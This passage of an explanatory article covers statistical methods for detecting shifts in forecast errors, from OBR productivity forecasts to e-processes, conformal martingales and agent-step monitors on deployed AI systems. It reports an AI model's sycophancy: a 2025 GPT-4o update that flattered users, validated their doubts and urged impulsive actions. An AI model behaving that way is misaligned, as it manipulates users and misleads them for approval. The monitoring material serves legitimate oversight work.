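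Now suppose the average stays at 40 but high or low counts last longer, so that only a tenth of the gap between a count and the average closes each month. After a count of 50, the forecast of 45 is 4 too low. After a count of 30, the forecast of 35 is 4 too high. These errors make the model less accurate, but they average out to zero and don't build up in one direction.

Location shifts do even more harm to long-range forecasts. The model's forecast closes half the remaining gap to the old average of 40 each month, so its forecast for a year ahead is almost exactly 40 and will be about 10 too low. The OBR forecasts five years ahead. *The Missing Link*, from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), attributes the OBR's productivity errors largely to forecasting this kind of return to an old average growth rate instead of analysing emerging trends.

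### Ways to correct a forecast

The simplest remedy is to add the latest error to the next forecast. If the security model's forecast was 5 too low last month, the team adds 5 to this month's forecast. This corrects for a location shift after one observation, and the team doesn't need to know what caused the shift.

Adding last month's error to this month's forecast also adds last month's noise. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, this doubles the variance of the forecast error. A shift must therefore be larger than one standard deviation of the noise before adding a single error helps. Adding the average of the last seven errors increases the variance by only a seventh, so it helps once the shift exceeds 0.38 standard deviations, provided that all seven errors came after the shift.

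Correcting the Federal Reserve's inflation projections by the previous year's error would have worked for 2022, while the shock lasted, but not for 2023, when it faded. Inflation in 2021 exceeded the projection by about 4 points. Adding 4 points to the 2022 projection of 2.6% would have given 6.6%, much closer to the actual rate. The error for 2022 was about 3 points, and adding that to the 2023 projection would have given about 6%, roughly twice the actual rate.

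Other remedies change how much old data the model uses. In Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, the forecaster has three such options:

- A *rolling window* uses only a fixed number of recent observations.
- *Exponential weighting* uses every observation but gives older ones steadily less weight.
- *Averaging over windows* makes a separate forecast from each possible window ending today, then averages the forecasts.

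The next table compares them for a model that forecasts the average of past data. The team has 60 months of data from before a possible shift and seven from after it. Each figure is the expected squared error in estimating the current average, with the noise variance set to 1. The exponential method gives 10% of the weight to the latest month.

| Shift (standard deviations) | All 67 months | Last 7 months only | Exponential weights | Average over all windows |
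|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 3.22 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 1.80 |

Using only the last seven months removes the bias but leaves a noisy estimate, while using all 67 months reduces the noise but leaves the bias. The other two methods leave some of each, and neither requires the team to know whether or when the shift happened. The seven-month window does so well after a large shift only because it happens to begin when the shift did.

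Even a forecaster who knows when the change happened may want to keep some older data. With a shift of 0.5, the best single window contains the seven new months and three old ones, and its figure is 0.12. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003) found in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* that the best window depends on the direction of a break as well as its size. In models that forecast a series from its own past values, estimates from short samples are biased, and adding data from before the break can reduce that bias.

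### Does reacting early pay?

Eklund and colleagues compared these methods with a strategy of watching for a break and reacting to it. Their forecaster uses all the data until a CUSUM-type test raises an alarm, then assumes the break has just happened. After a short wait for new data, the forecaster mixes in a second model fitted only to observations after the alarm. The second model's weight rises from zero in equal steps until it has fully replaced the first.

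In simulations, monitoring for breaks improved forecasts slightly when there was a break and made them slightly worse when breaks were minor. The methods that discount old data sometimes did much better after large breaks. In tests of simple forecasting models on about 200 UK and US economic series, averaging over windows did best on the UK series, where breaks were relatively common. The 2010 paper suggests it as a useful default.

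The gain from monitoring is modest because the test finds a break late and may miss a small one. By the time the new model has enough data to be useful, much of the damage to the forecasts has already happened. Eklund and colleagues also had to choose the waiting and mixing periods arbitrarily, so tuning them might improve the results somewhat.

It is less clear which alternative is best. In theory, exponential weighting beats rolling windows, which beat averaging, for a series whose mean shifts at random times. But Eklund and colleagues cite two studies that complicate this ranking. Pesaran and Pick found that the results of exponential weighting depend heavily on how fast the weights decline. Clark and McCracken found that a fixed rolling window and a form of exponential weighting were consistently among the worst methods, while averaging across models was among the best. Averaging is a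 sensible choice for someone with little idea of how often shifts occur, because it seldom does very badly.

Many breaks are also too small to be worth modelling. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, tested whether discarding the data from before a break would reduce the expected squared error, which is a stricter test than whether a break exists. For a simple average, discarding the earlier data reduces this error only if the shift exceeds σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations before and after the break. With 60 months before the break and seven after, the threshold is 0.4 standard deviations, or 2.4 incidents if the noise has a standard deviation of 6.

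The security team's seven errors average 2.7, just above that figure, but the estimate is too uncertain to justify dropping the old data. Boot and Pick's test divides the estimated shift by 2.4 and squares the result, which gives about 1.3. With a known break date, the 5% cut-off is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for the usual test of whether there was any shift. The errors would have to average about 6.3 to pass Boot and Pick's test and 4.7 to pass the usual one. The larger set of errors, which averages 10, passes both easily.

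Boot and Pick tested a large collection of US macroeconomic series for breaks that mattered for forecasting, without assuming that the break dates were known. Andrews's standard test found two to three times as many breaks as theirs did. Modelling only the breaks that mattered for forecasting also produced substantially lower average squared errors than modelling every break the standard test found.

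These results count against refitting a model at every alarm, but they measure only forecast accuracy. A missed break can do more harm than a slightly worse forecast. *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* (Chiu, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) presents a test designed for the Bank of England to address this problem. Almost ten years after the 2008–09 recession, the Bank had only about 30 quarterly post-recession forecast errors, while standard tests need about 100 to work well. A missed fall in productivity growth could distort its wage forecast, then its inflation forecast, and finally its choice of interest rate.

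Chiu and colleagues therefore choose the significance level by weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed break. Suppose a forecaster has ten independent errors with known noise and thinks a bias of half a standard deviation is as likely as no bias. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the best significance level is about 22%. The conventional 5% would be best only if a false alarm did about three times as much harm as a miss.

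Christensen and Thwaites estimated that if the OBR lowered its forecast for productivity growth by 0.2 points a year, the government would have to fill a £14 billion gap in the public finances by 2029–30 to meet its own rules. Cutting the forecast unnecessarily could therefore lead to unnecessary tax rises, while a forecast that stays too high lets the government promise spending it can't afford.

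### How much to correct for a half-believed break

A forecaster who is unsure whether the average has shifted can also adjust part of the way. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the average has just risen by one standard deviation, and plans to add a fraction w of the average of the next m errors to later forecasts. If the shift is real, the remaining bias is 1 − w, and the squared bias is (1 − w)². Whether or not it is real, the noise in the m errors adds w²/m to the variance. The expected cost is:

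½(1 − w)² + w²/m

The cost is lowest when w = ½ / (½ + 1/m).

| Errors since the possible shift (m) | Best fraction to add | Cost of no correction | Cost of full correction | Cost of best partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 78% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

After one error, a full correction is twice as bad as none, but adding a third of the error to the next forecast is better than either. By the seventh error, the forecaster should add most of the average error, which is only slightly better than a full correction. Partial correction is therefore most useful at the start of a run, when the evidence is weakest.

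This rule fixes the fraction before the errors arrive. A forecaster who has updated the probability of a shift can use that probability as the fraction instead. If the size of the shift is known, multiplying it by the probability gives the adjustment with the lowest expected squared error. For the ten-error series, a prior rate of 1/100 gave a probability of 0.71 for a one-unit shift, so the best adjustment is to add 0.71. The expected squared difference between the adjustment and the true shift is then 0.21, compared with 0.29 for adding the full unit and 0.71 for leaving the forecast alone.

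A partial correction will be wrong whether or not the shift happened. If the average rose by 1, forecasts will still be 0.29 too low. A partial correction suits a number that the forecaster can revise every month, since later errors will move the probability of a shift towards 0 or 1. It is less useful for a decision that can't be split, such as whether to close a hospital ward.

The OBR's 1.25% was in effect a partial correction, a little over halfway from the pre-crisis 2.2% to the post-crisis 0.5%. This limited how much the faulty data affected its assumption. If it had moved all the way to 0.5%, its assumption would now be about 0.7 points below average growth since 2019. Nobody at the time could have known how large the data revision would be, so the near-perfect match between 1.25% and that average was partly luck.

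### When the bias itself changes

All these corrections assume that recent errors predict the next ones. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, which describes research by Frydman and Tabor (2025), examines that assumption for US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021. Earlier research had found that when professional forecasters raised their forecasts, inflation usually turned out higher than the new forecast, as though they had revised too little. A user could correct for this by adding to the forecast after every upward revision.

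| Period | Average error after an upward revision of 1 point | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | +1.12 | 0.60 |
| 1980–2019 | +0.07 | 0.14 |

Someone who estimated the correction using data from the 1970s would have added about 1.1 points for each point of revision. Over the next four decades, the right correction was close to zero. The relationship was positive again in 2020 and 2021, but those years include only eight observations.

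The two estimates in the table differ by about 1.7 standard errors, which on its own is only moderate evidence of a change. Frydman and Tabor also searched the whole record for breaks without choosing the dates in advance, and found that the relationship was significantly positive only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974. The average error also shifted over time, as Capistrán Carmona had found for the Federal Reserve.

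Frydman and Tabor argue that such shifts don't make the forecasters irrational, because nobody can assign probabilities to unprecedented changes. Hajdini and Kurmann, whose work they discuss, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which inflation switches between recurring regimes. If regimes recur, a forecaster can learn from a long record which correction to use when an old regime returns. If they don't, a correction learned from an earlier regime may be worthless in the next, and the forecaster has to rely on the few errors made since the last change.

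## Monitors on deployed AI systems

A company that runs an AI assistant may record thousands of outcomes a day, while the OBR, an economic forecaster, waits a year for each annual figure. But those outcomes seldom behave like the independent, normally distributed errors that a standard CUSUM assumes.

Most monitors on AI systems track a rate. For example, a company might use a second program, called a classifier, to read each of its AI assistant's outputs and flag any that seem to break the company's rules. If the classifier flagged 2% of outputs during a trial period that went well, the company might forecast 2% for next week. A flag rate of 3% would then be a forecast error of +1 percentage point. The company can also monitor refusals, failed tasks or a classifier's mistakes this way, although it may have to wait for the correct answers before it can count mistakes.

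The company expects four flags in 200 outputs. If flags are independent, the standard deviation of the count is about 2, and ten flags would be three standard deviations above the forecast. But a user who receives one flagged output may well send a similar request again. If flags always came in groups of five, the standard deviation would be about 4.5, and ten flags would not be unusual. Numerical scores have the same problem. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, point out that scores for successive steps of an AI system's work are generally not independent draws from one fixed distribution.

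### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An *e-process* is a running score of evidence against the claim that nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines it as a non-negative score that, if the claim is true, averages at most 1 no matter when the user chooses to stop.

It works like a bet with play money. The company starts with one unit. Before each output, it bets that the flag rate has risen from 2% to 4%. A flag is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so each flag multiplies the money by 2. An unflagged output is slightly less likely at 4%, so it multiplies the money by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98), which is exactly 1, so the company can expect to make money only if the rate has gone up.

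| Flags in 200 outputs | Evidence after 200 outputs |
|---|---|
| 4 (the forecast) | 0.3 |
| 8 (the average at a 4% rate) | 5 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 |

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if nothing has changed, the probability that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, and ten flags are just enough to reach it. If the score reached 20 more than 5% of the time when nothing had changed, a player who started with 1 unit and always stopped at 20 would end with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

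The company can therefore check after every output, for as long as it likes, without raising the false-alarm rate. But it needs somewhat stronger evidence than it would with a conventional test run once, after exactly 200 outputs, where eight flags would be significant at the 5% level. If the rate really has doubled, the bet takes about 400 outputs on average to reach 20.

Ville's result holds as long as the chance that the next output gets a flag, given everything so far, is never above 2% before the change. The flags don't have to be independent or occur at a constant rate. Repeated requests from one user break the 2% limit, because after one flag the chance of another is higher. A simple precaution is to count only one randomly chosen output per user per day.

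If the company doesn't know how large a rise to bet on, it can divide its starting money equally among bets on 3%, 4% and 8% and add up the results. This is still a fair game, and it yields at least a third of the evidence that the best of the three bets would have given alone. At a true rate of 4%, a threefold reduction in evidence delays detection by about 140 outputs.

### Restarting the bet

A single bet has the same weakness as Wald's test, because the company must first win back whatever it lost before the change. After 1,000 outputs with exactly the expected 20 flags, its initial stake of one unit has shrunk to about 1/570 of a unit. If the flag rate then doubles, detection takes about 1,200 outputs instead of 400.

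Shin and colleagues solve this with an *e-detector*, which starts a new one-unit bet at every output and keeps the old ones running. The user can add up all the bets or take the largest. With the multiplier for the latest output written as L, the updates are:

- sum: new score = L × (old score + 1)
- largest: new score = L × (old score, or 1 if that is greater)

Written in logarithms, the second rule is CUSUM.

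An alarm at a score of 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 outputs. If nothing has changed, each bet is worth at most one unit on average. One bet starts with each output, so the average sum of the bets when the alarm sounds is at most the average number of outputs so far. Since the sum is always at least 10,000 at that moment, the average number of outputs must be at least 10,000 too. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the user can't work out a tighter threshold, because it always reaches a given score at least as early as the largest bet does.

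In their example, they wanted to detect when the average margin of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, rose from −1 point or worse to better than +1. The margins varied too irregularly to fit a standard distribution, so they assumed only that no team would win by more than 80 points. They set the detector to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

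### When the monitor watches a score

Many monitors produce a numerical score, such as the size of a prediction error, instead of a yes-or-no flag. *Conformal* methods rank each new score against reference scores from a normal period, so they work without a known score distribution. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) define the resulting p-value as the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. If two of 99 reference scores are at least as large, the p-value is 3/100.

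This p-value is valid if the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that in normal times every ordering of them is equally likely. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that data collected over time often fail this condition because of autocorrelation. They also point out that false alarms accumulate when a system checks many outputs separately.

A *conformal test martingale*, developed by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, instead combines the p-values into one score by betting on them. One simple bet multiplies the score by 1.5 minus the p-value, so a p-value of 0.03 multiplies it by 1.47 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and Ville's result applies.

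These monitors often rank the absolute size of each error, which discards its direction. To detect whether its forecasts have become too low, a team should rank the signed errors, so that a low p-value means an unusually positive error.

### Ignoring harmless changes

A conformal test martingale can raise an alarm when the inputs change, even if the model works as well as before. Suppose 80% of requests to the assistant are short questions, which are flagged 1% of the time, and 20% involve long documents, which are flagged 6% of the time. The overall flag rate is 2%. If new business customers raise the share of long documents to 60%, that rate will rise to 4%, although the assistant handles each kind of request exactly as before.

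The remedy is to reweight the reference data. Long documents are now three times as common and short questions half as common, so the company should give the old results for long documents three times the weight and those for short questions half the weight. The forecast then becomes 4%, which matches the observed rate.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) automates this for prediction models by running two martingales side by side. The first uses only the inputs and measures how much they differ from familiar ones. When it passes a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and reweights the reference errors accordingly. The second martingale then tests whether the model's errors are larger than expected from the reweighted reference errors.

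Together, the two martingales give a rough diagnosis, which Prinster and colleagues illustrate with imagined scenarios for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If only the input martingale grows, the mix of inputs has changed harmlessly, as with an influx of young adults, whose risk is easy to predict. If both grow, the new inputs are probably too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work, as with patients much older than any in the training data. If only the error martingale grows, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as with a new microbe that is especially severe in children.

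In one experiment, a model made 3,000 predictions of results from a US survey of medical spending, and the mix of people changed after the 500th. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. No alarm was needed, because the model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. In another experiment, which used photographs, the standard martingale reacted to a slight change in brightness that affected fewer than half of the images. WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe level of change, with 70% of the images altered.

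Prinster and colleagues also changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes. They counted how many predictions it took to detect the change with WATCH and with an earlier method that tracks how often the true value falls outside the prediction interval.

| Data | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | Earlier method, same guarantee | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Earlier method, same average run length |
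|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times faster under the strict guarantee, but it loses most of that advantage if a team accepts an occasional false alarm. It is also no faster than a standard conformal martingale, which needed 115 predictions on the medical data. The reason to use WATCH is that it gives fewer unnecessary alarms.

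The theory behind it needed a correction. The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption, and the fifth includes a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem allows a shift to depend on which values came earlier, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say the experiments are unaffected.

### Changes that come late

Two papers from autumn 2026 study how the detection delay depends on how long the system ran normally before the change. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved that a standard conformal martingale can have a delay proportional to this normal period, for the same reason that the company's single bet shrank to 1/570. They instead start a new bet at every observation, as an e-detector does. To limit the probability of *ever* giving a false alarm, they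 split one starting unit among all the bets, so later bets start with less money. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the normal period.

They also studied methods that guarantee an average run length. The delays of Vovk's versions can grow with the square root of the average run length, while those of the restarted versions grow only with its logarithm. For an average run length of 10,000, the square root is 100 and the logarithm is about 9, though each must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the change. In the limit of late changes and rare false alarms, no method can do better than the restarted versions, even one that knows the distributions before and after the change.

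The most striking simulation raised the average of normally distributed data by 1.2 standard deviations, with the probability of a false alarm limited to 5%. Over 50 simulated streams for each change date, the restarted method detected the change about 350 times faster when the change came latest. The gap was this large largely because the bet typically loses about two-thirds of the money with every observation before the change. A more cautious bet would lose less in that period and so narrow the gap.

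Even with restarts, the scores gathered after a change soon become part of the record used to judge new ones. If the change comes early, most of the record will eventually date from after it, and the new behaviour will look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) avoids this by ranking every score against a fixed reference set, as some earlier methods do.

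A fixed reference set may be unrepresentative, so the method applies a penalty to every bet to cover the possible error in the ranks. At 95% confidence, that error could be as large as 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 reference scores and 13.6 points with 100. If the scores are normally distributed, the method can't reliably detect shifts smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations with 1,000 scores, or 0.5 with 100. A company that expects subtle changes should therefore collect a large reference set while it trusts the system.

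At each step, the method divides its money between holding cash, betting that scores have risen and betting that they have fallen. It also spreads its starting unit of money over all possible start dates, so a bet that starts after 4,000 normal scores receives only about 1/400,000 of the unit. Successful bets grow exponentially, so they need only a moderate number of steps to make up for such a small stake.

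In one simulation, scores rose by one standard deviation after a quiet period of up to 4,000 observations. An earlier method with a fixed reference set took a median of 24 observations to detect an immediate rise and 216 to detect one that came after 4,000. With the new method, the delay grew by only two to four observations each time the quiet period became 2.7 times as long. Liu and colleagues also monitored an image classifier's uncertainty as it processed 8,000 clean pictures and then severely corrupted ones. The new method detected the change after a median of 51 corrupted pictures, and the earlier method after 245. The earlier method was faster when only 125 clean pictures came first, because it places no bets during a warm-up period and so had lost no money.

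The same paper proves that any method that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm must take somewhat longer to detect a change after a longer quiet period. An average-run-length guarantee therefore remains the better choice for a company that can tolerate occasional false alarms.

### Monitoring an AI agent at work

The same mathematics can detect trouble within a single task. An *AI agent* works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, running code and writing an answer. Developers often use a second model, a *verifier*, to score each step. A low score suggests trouble, but developers can't tell from the score how often stopping the agent would end a run that would have succeeded.

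E-valuator turns the scores into a stopping rule with a known error rate. It uses a few hundred past runs whose results are known:

1. On some of these runs, it trains a simple classifier for each step to estimate, from the scores so far, the odds that the run will fail.
2. It divides those odds by the overall odds of failure. The result estimates how many times more probable these scores are in a failing run than in a successful one.
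3. It calculates this ratio at every step of the remaining successful runs and records each run's highest value.
4. It sets the threshold so that few successful runs would ever have crossed it.

Step 4 is necessary because Ville's threshold is guaranteed to keep false alarms within the permitted rate only if the ratios are exact. A version that used estimated ratios with a threshold based on Ville's result exceeded its permitted rate on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. For a 5% false-alarm rate with the paper's settings, the calibrated threshold requires at least 116 successful runs for step 3. With fewer, the rule never stops a run.

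Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Rule | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
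| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

These figures are better evidence of the method's advantage over the alternatives than of its readiness for use, because few companies would want to stop 31% of successful runs. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with a permitted rate of 30%, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other rules took at least 6.8. Stopping early also saved computation. In one comparison on the same problems, the agent used 84% as much text as when it always finished, but the share of answers it got right fell from 57% to 49%. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong or missing answer would be.

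E-valuator doesn't by itself detect a regime change. It assumes that new runs resemble the ones used for calibration, and a new version of the agent or the verifier could break that assumption. But a company could track the share of runs that E-valuator stops and use a betting test to detect a rise, as with flags.

### Changes that companies noticed late

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company spent two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

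Three days is fast, but OpenAI had missed the problem in every formal check before the launch. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction.

The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI notes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A monitor on ratings might therefore have shown them above forecast, which would have looked like good news. A company should investigate an unexpected improvement as carefully as an unexpected decline.

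Anthropic took longer to find faults later that year. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened its Claude models' answers between August and early September, according to the company's report, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, and that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

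The bugs were hard to see in overall figures because they affected only some requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, were affected in the worst hour, on 31 August. If a bug like that triples the failure rate from 2% to 6% on 16% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 2.64%. A bet tuned to that rise needs about 3,200 requests to reach the 5% threshold. A bet on the affected servers alone would reach it after about 800 requests to the whole service. Even if the company watched ten groups of servers and divided the 5% among them, it would need only about 1,300. Monitoring each part separately is therefore worthwhile, provided that the thresholds allow for the number of parts.

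Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from 2026, when three changes to the company's programming tool, Claude Code, had overlapping effects. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default. From 26 March a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April an instruction to keep answers short made the model worse at coding. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

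Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and resolved the last of the three problems on 20 April. At first it found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Meanwhile, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

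### Model, users or grader

Even a prompt and correct alarm doesn't identify what changed. A rise in the flag rate from 2% to 4% has at least three possible explanations, all of which produce the same run of positive errors in the monitor. A new version of the model might break the rules twice as often. The users might have changed, as when long documents went from 20% to 60% of requests. Or the grader, the classifier that flags outputs, might have improved. If 4% of outputs had been breaking the rules all along and the old classifier caught half of them, a new one that catches them all will double the flag rate.

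The company can separate these explanations if it prepares while the system is working well. It needs a fixed set of test prompts, the model's answers to them and the grader's verdicts on those answers. After an alarm, it makes two comparisons:

1. Run today's grader on the *saved* answers. Neither the prompts nor the answers have changed, so if more of them receive flags than before, the grader has changed.
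2. Give the same prompts to today's model, and use today's grader on both the new answers and the saved ones. If more of the new answers receive flags, the model has changed.

| What changed | Saved answers, today's grader | New answers compared with saved ones, today's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same flag rate as before | More flags |
| Users | Same flag rate as before | No difference |
| Grader | Higher flag rate than before | No difference |

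If neither comparison shows a difference, the most likely explanation is a change in the users. The company can check by sorting live requests into types and comparing the flag rate within each type. In the example, the rates would still be 1% for short questions and 6% for long documents. Two causes can occur together, for instance when a new model attracts new customers, but the comparisons still help because each measures one change while holding the others constant.

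Comparing new answers with saved ones takes many prompts. In one of the broader tests in Anthropic's 2026 investigation, the instruction to keep answers short caused a 3% drop. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. If the company tests the two versions on different prompts, it needs about 2,900 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. Using the same prompts for both removes the variation in difficulty. If, of all prompts, the new version fails on 5% that the old one got right and succeeds on 2% that the old one got wrong, about 600 prompts are enough.

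A model's answers also vary between attempts, so some prompts will change from success to failure even if the model is the same. The company should run the old version twice while it still can, to learn how much variation to expect.

A fixed set of test prompts can detect only the failures it covers. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, so rerunning them would have shown nothing wrong. The prompts must also reach the model by the same route as users' requests. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface through which outside developers send requests directly to the model. A test set sent through that interface would have found no change. A test set of single questions would have missed the bug of 26 March, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. In either case, Anthropic could have wrongly blamed its users.

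The company should therefore add new prompts, especially ones based on users' complaints, and keep the old set unchanged for comparison. If it replaced the old prompts, the switch would be a fourth possible explanation for a change in the results.

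## Testing whether AI progress has changed pace

If AI progress speeds up, forecasts that extend the past trend will be too low, and each month's error will tend to be larger than the last. Growing errors are the typical sign of a change in slope, and they are easy to see with enough data. But only a handful of models set new records each year, and the tests that rank them go out of date quickly.

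### Putting models on one scale

Developers measure their models with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, so their scores would not show that o3 is better. Early models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

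A *capabilities index* gets round this by estimating one score per model from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together.

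On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 should score 17%, 28% and 93%, given their capabilities of 1.60, 1.77 and 2.65 on the index. An extra 0.1 of capability adds about 10 percentage points to the score near the middle of the range, but only 2 beyond GPT-5. A forecaster who watched only this benchmark would think progress had stalled, while one who watched a harder benchmark might think it had just sped up.

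The index's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The *slope ratio* is the growth rate of the index after a supposed change-point divided by the growth rate before it. A ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled. The ratio is the same on both versions of the index because the unit cancels out, but it would change if the index were converted to a nonlinear scale. Ho and colleagues found that each extra unit of capability multiplies the length of task a model can complete by about 40 (e^3.69). Steady growth on the index is therefore exponential growth in task length, and "acceleration" on the index means growth faster than that exponential trend.

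### How soon a faster pace can show

Ho and colleagues tested the slope ratio on simulated data, where they knew whether the pace had changed. Their program estimates the index, selects the record-setting models and fits two straight lines to them, joined at the breakpoint that gives the best fit. It reports an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold.

With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from 0.5 to 4 times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which surprised Ho and colleagues.

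When the pace had not changed, the program still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. The high false-alarm rate and the quick detection probably both occur because a slope fitted to two or three months of data is so uncertain that it often passes the threshold by chance, whatever the true pace.

A rough calculation shows how much waiting helps. Suppose the index rises by 0.352 a year and then by 0.689, the rates Ho and colleagues found in real data. One record-setting model appears each month, and the models' estimated capabilities scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.1. The forecaster knows the old trend and the date of the possible change, and wants to detect 90% of such accelerations.

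| Months since the change | Gap between new and old trends | False-alarm rate the forecaster must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.03% |

Waiting six months instead of three gives six and a half times as much evidence, because there are more errors and the later ones are larger. After a level shift, it would give only twice as much. Real forecasters will need longer than the table suggests, because they also have to estimate the old trend and the date of the change, but the pattern is still encouraging for anyone who can wait half a year.

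An alarm from a test with so many false positives should raise a forecaster's probability of an acceleration only a little. Suppose the test detects 90% of true accelerations and the forecaster starts with a 10% probability that one has happened. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 involve a true acceleration, and the test detects 90 of them. It also gives false alarms in 38% of the other 900, or 342. Only 90 of the 432 alarms are correct, so an alarm should raise the forecaster's probability from 10% to 21%.

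| False-positive rate | Probability after an alarm, starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 73% |
| 38% | 21% | 50% |
| 54% | 16% | 42% |

The absence of an alarm from the same test is stronger evidence, and lowers the 10% to about 2%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating alarms as a reason to investigate further, not as proof, and suggest that sequential testing methods might do better.

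### The break in 2024

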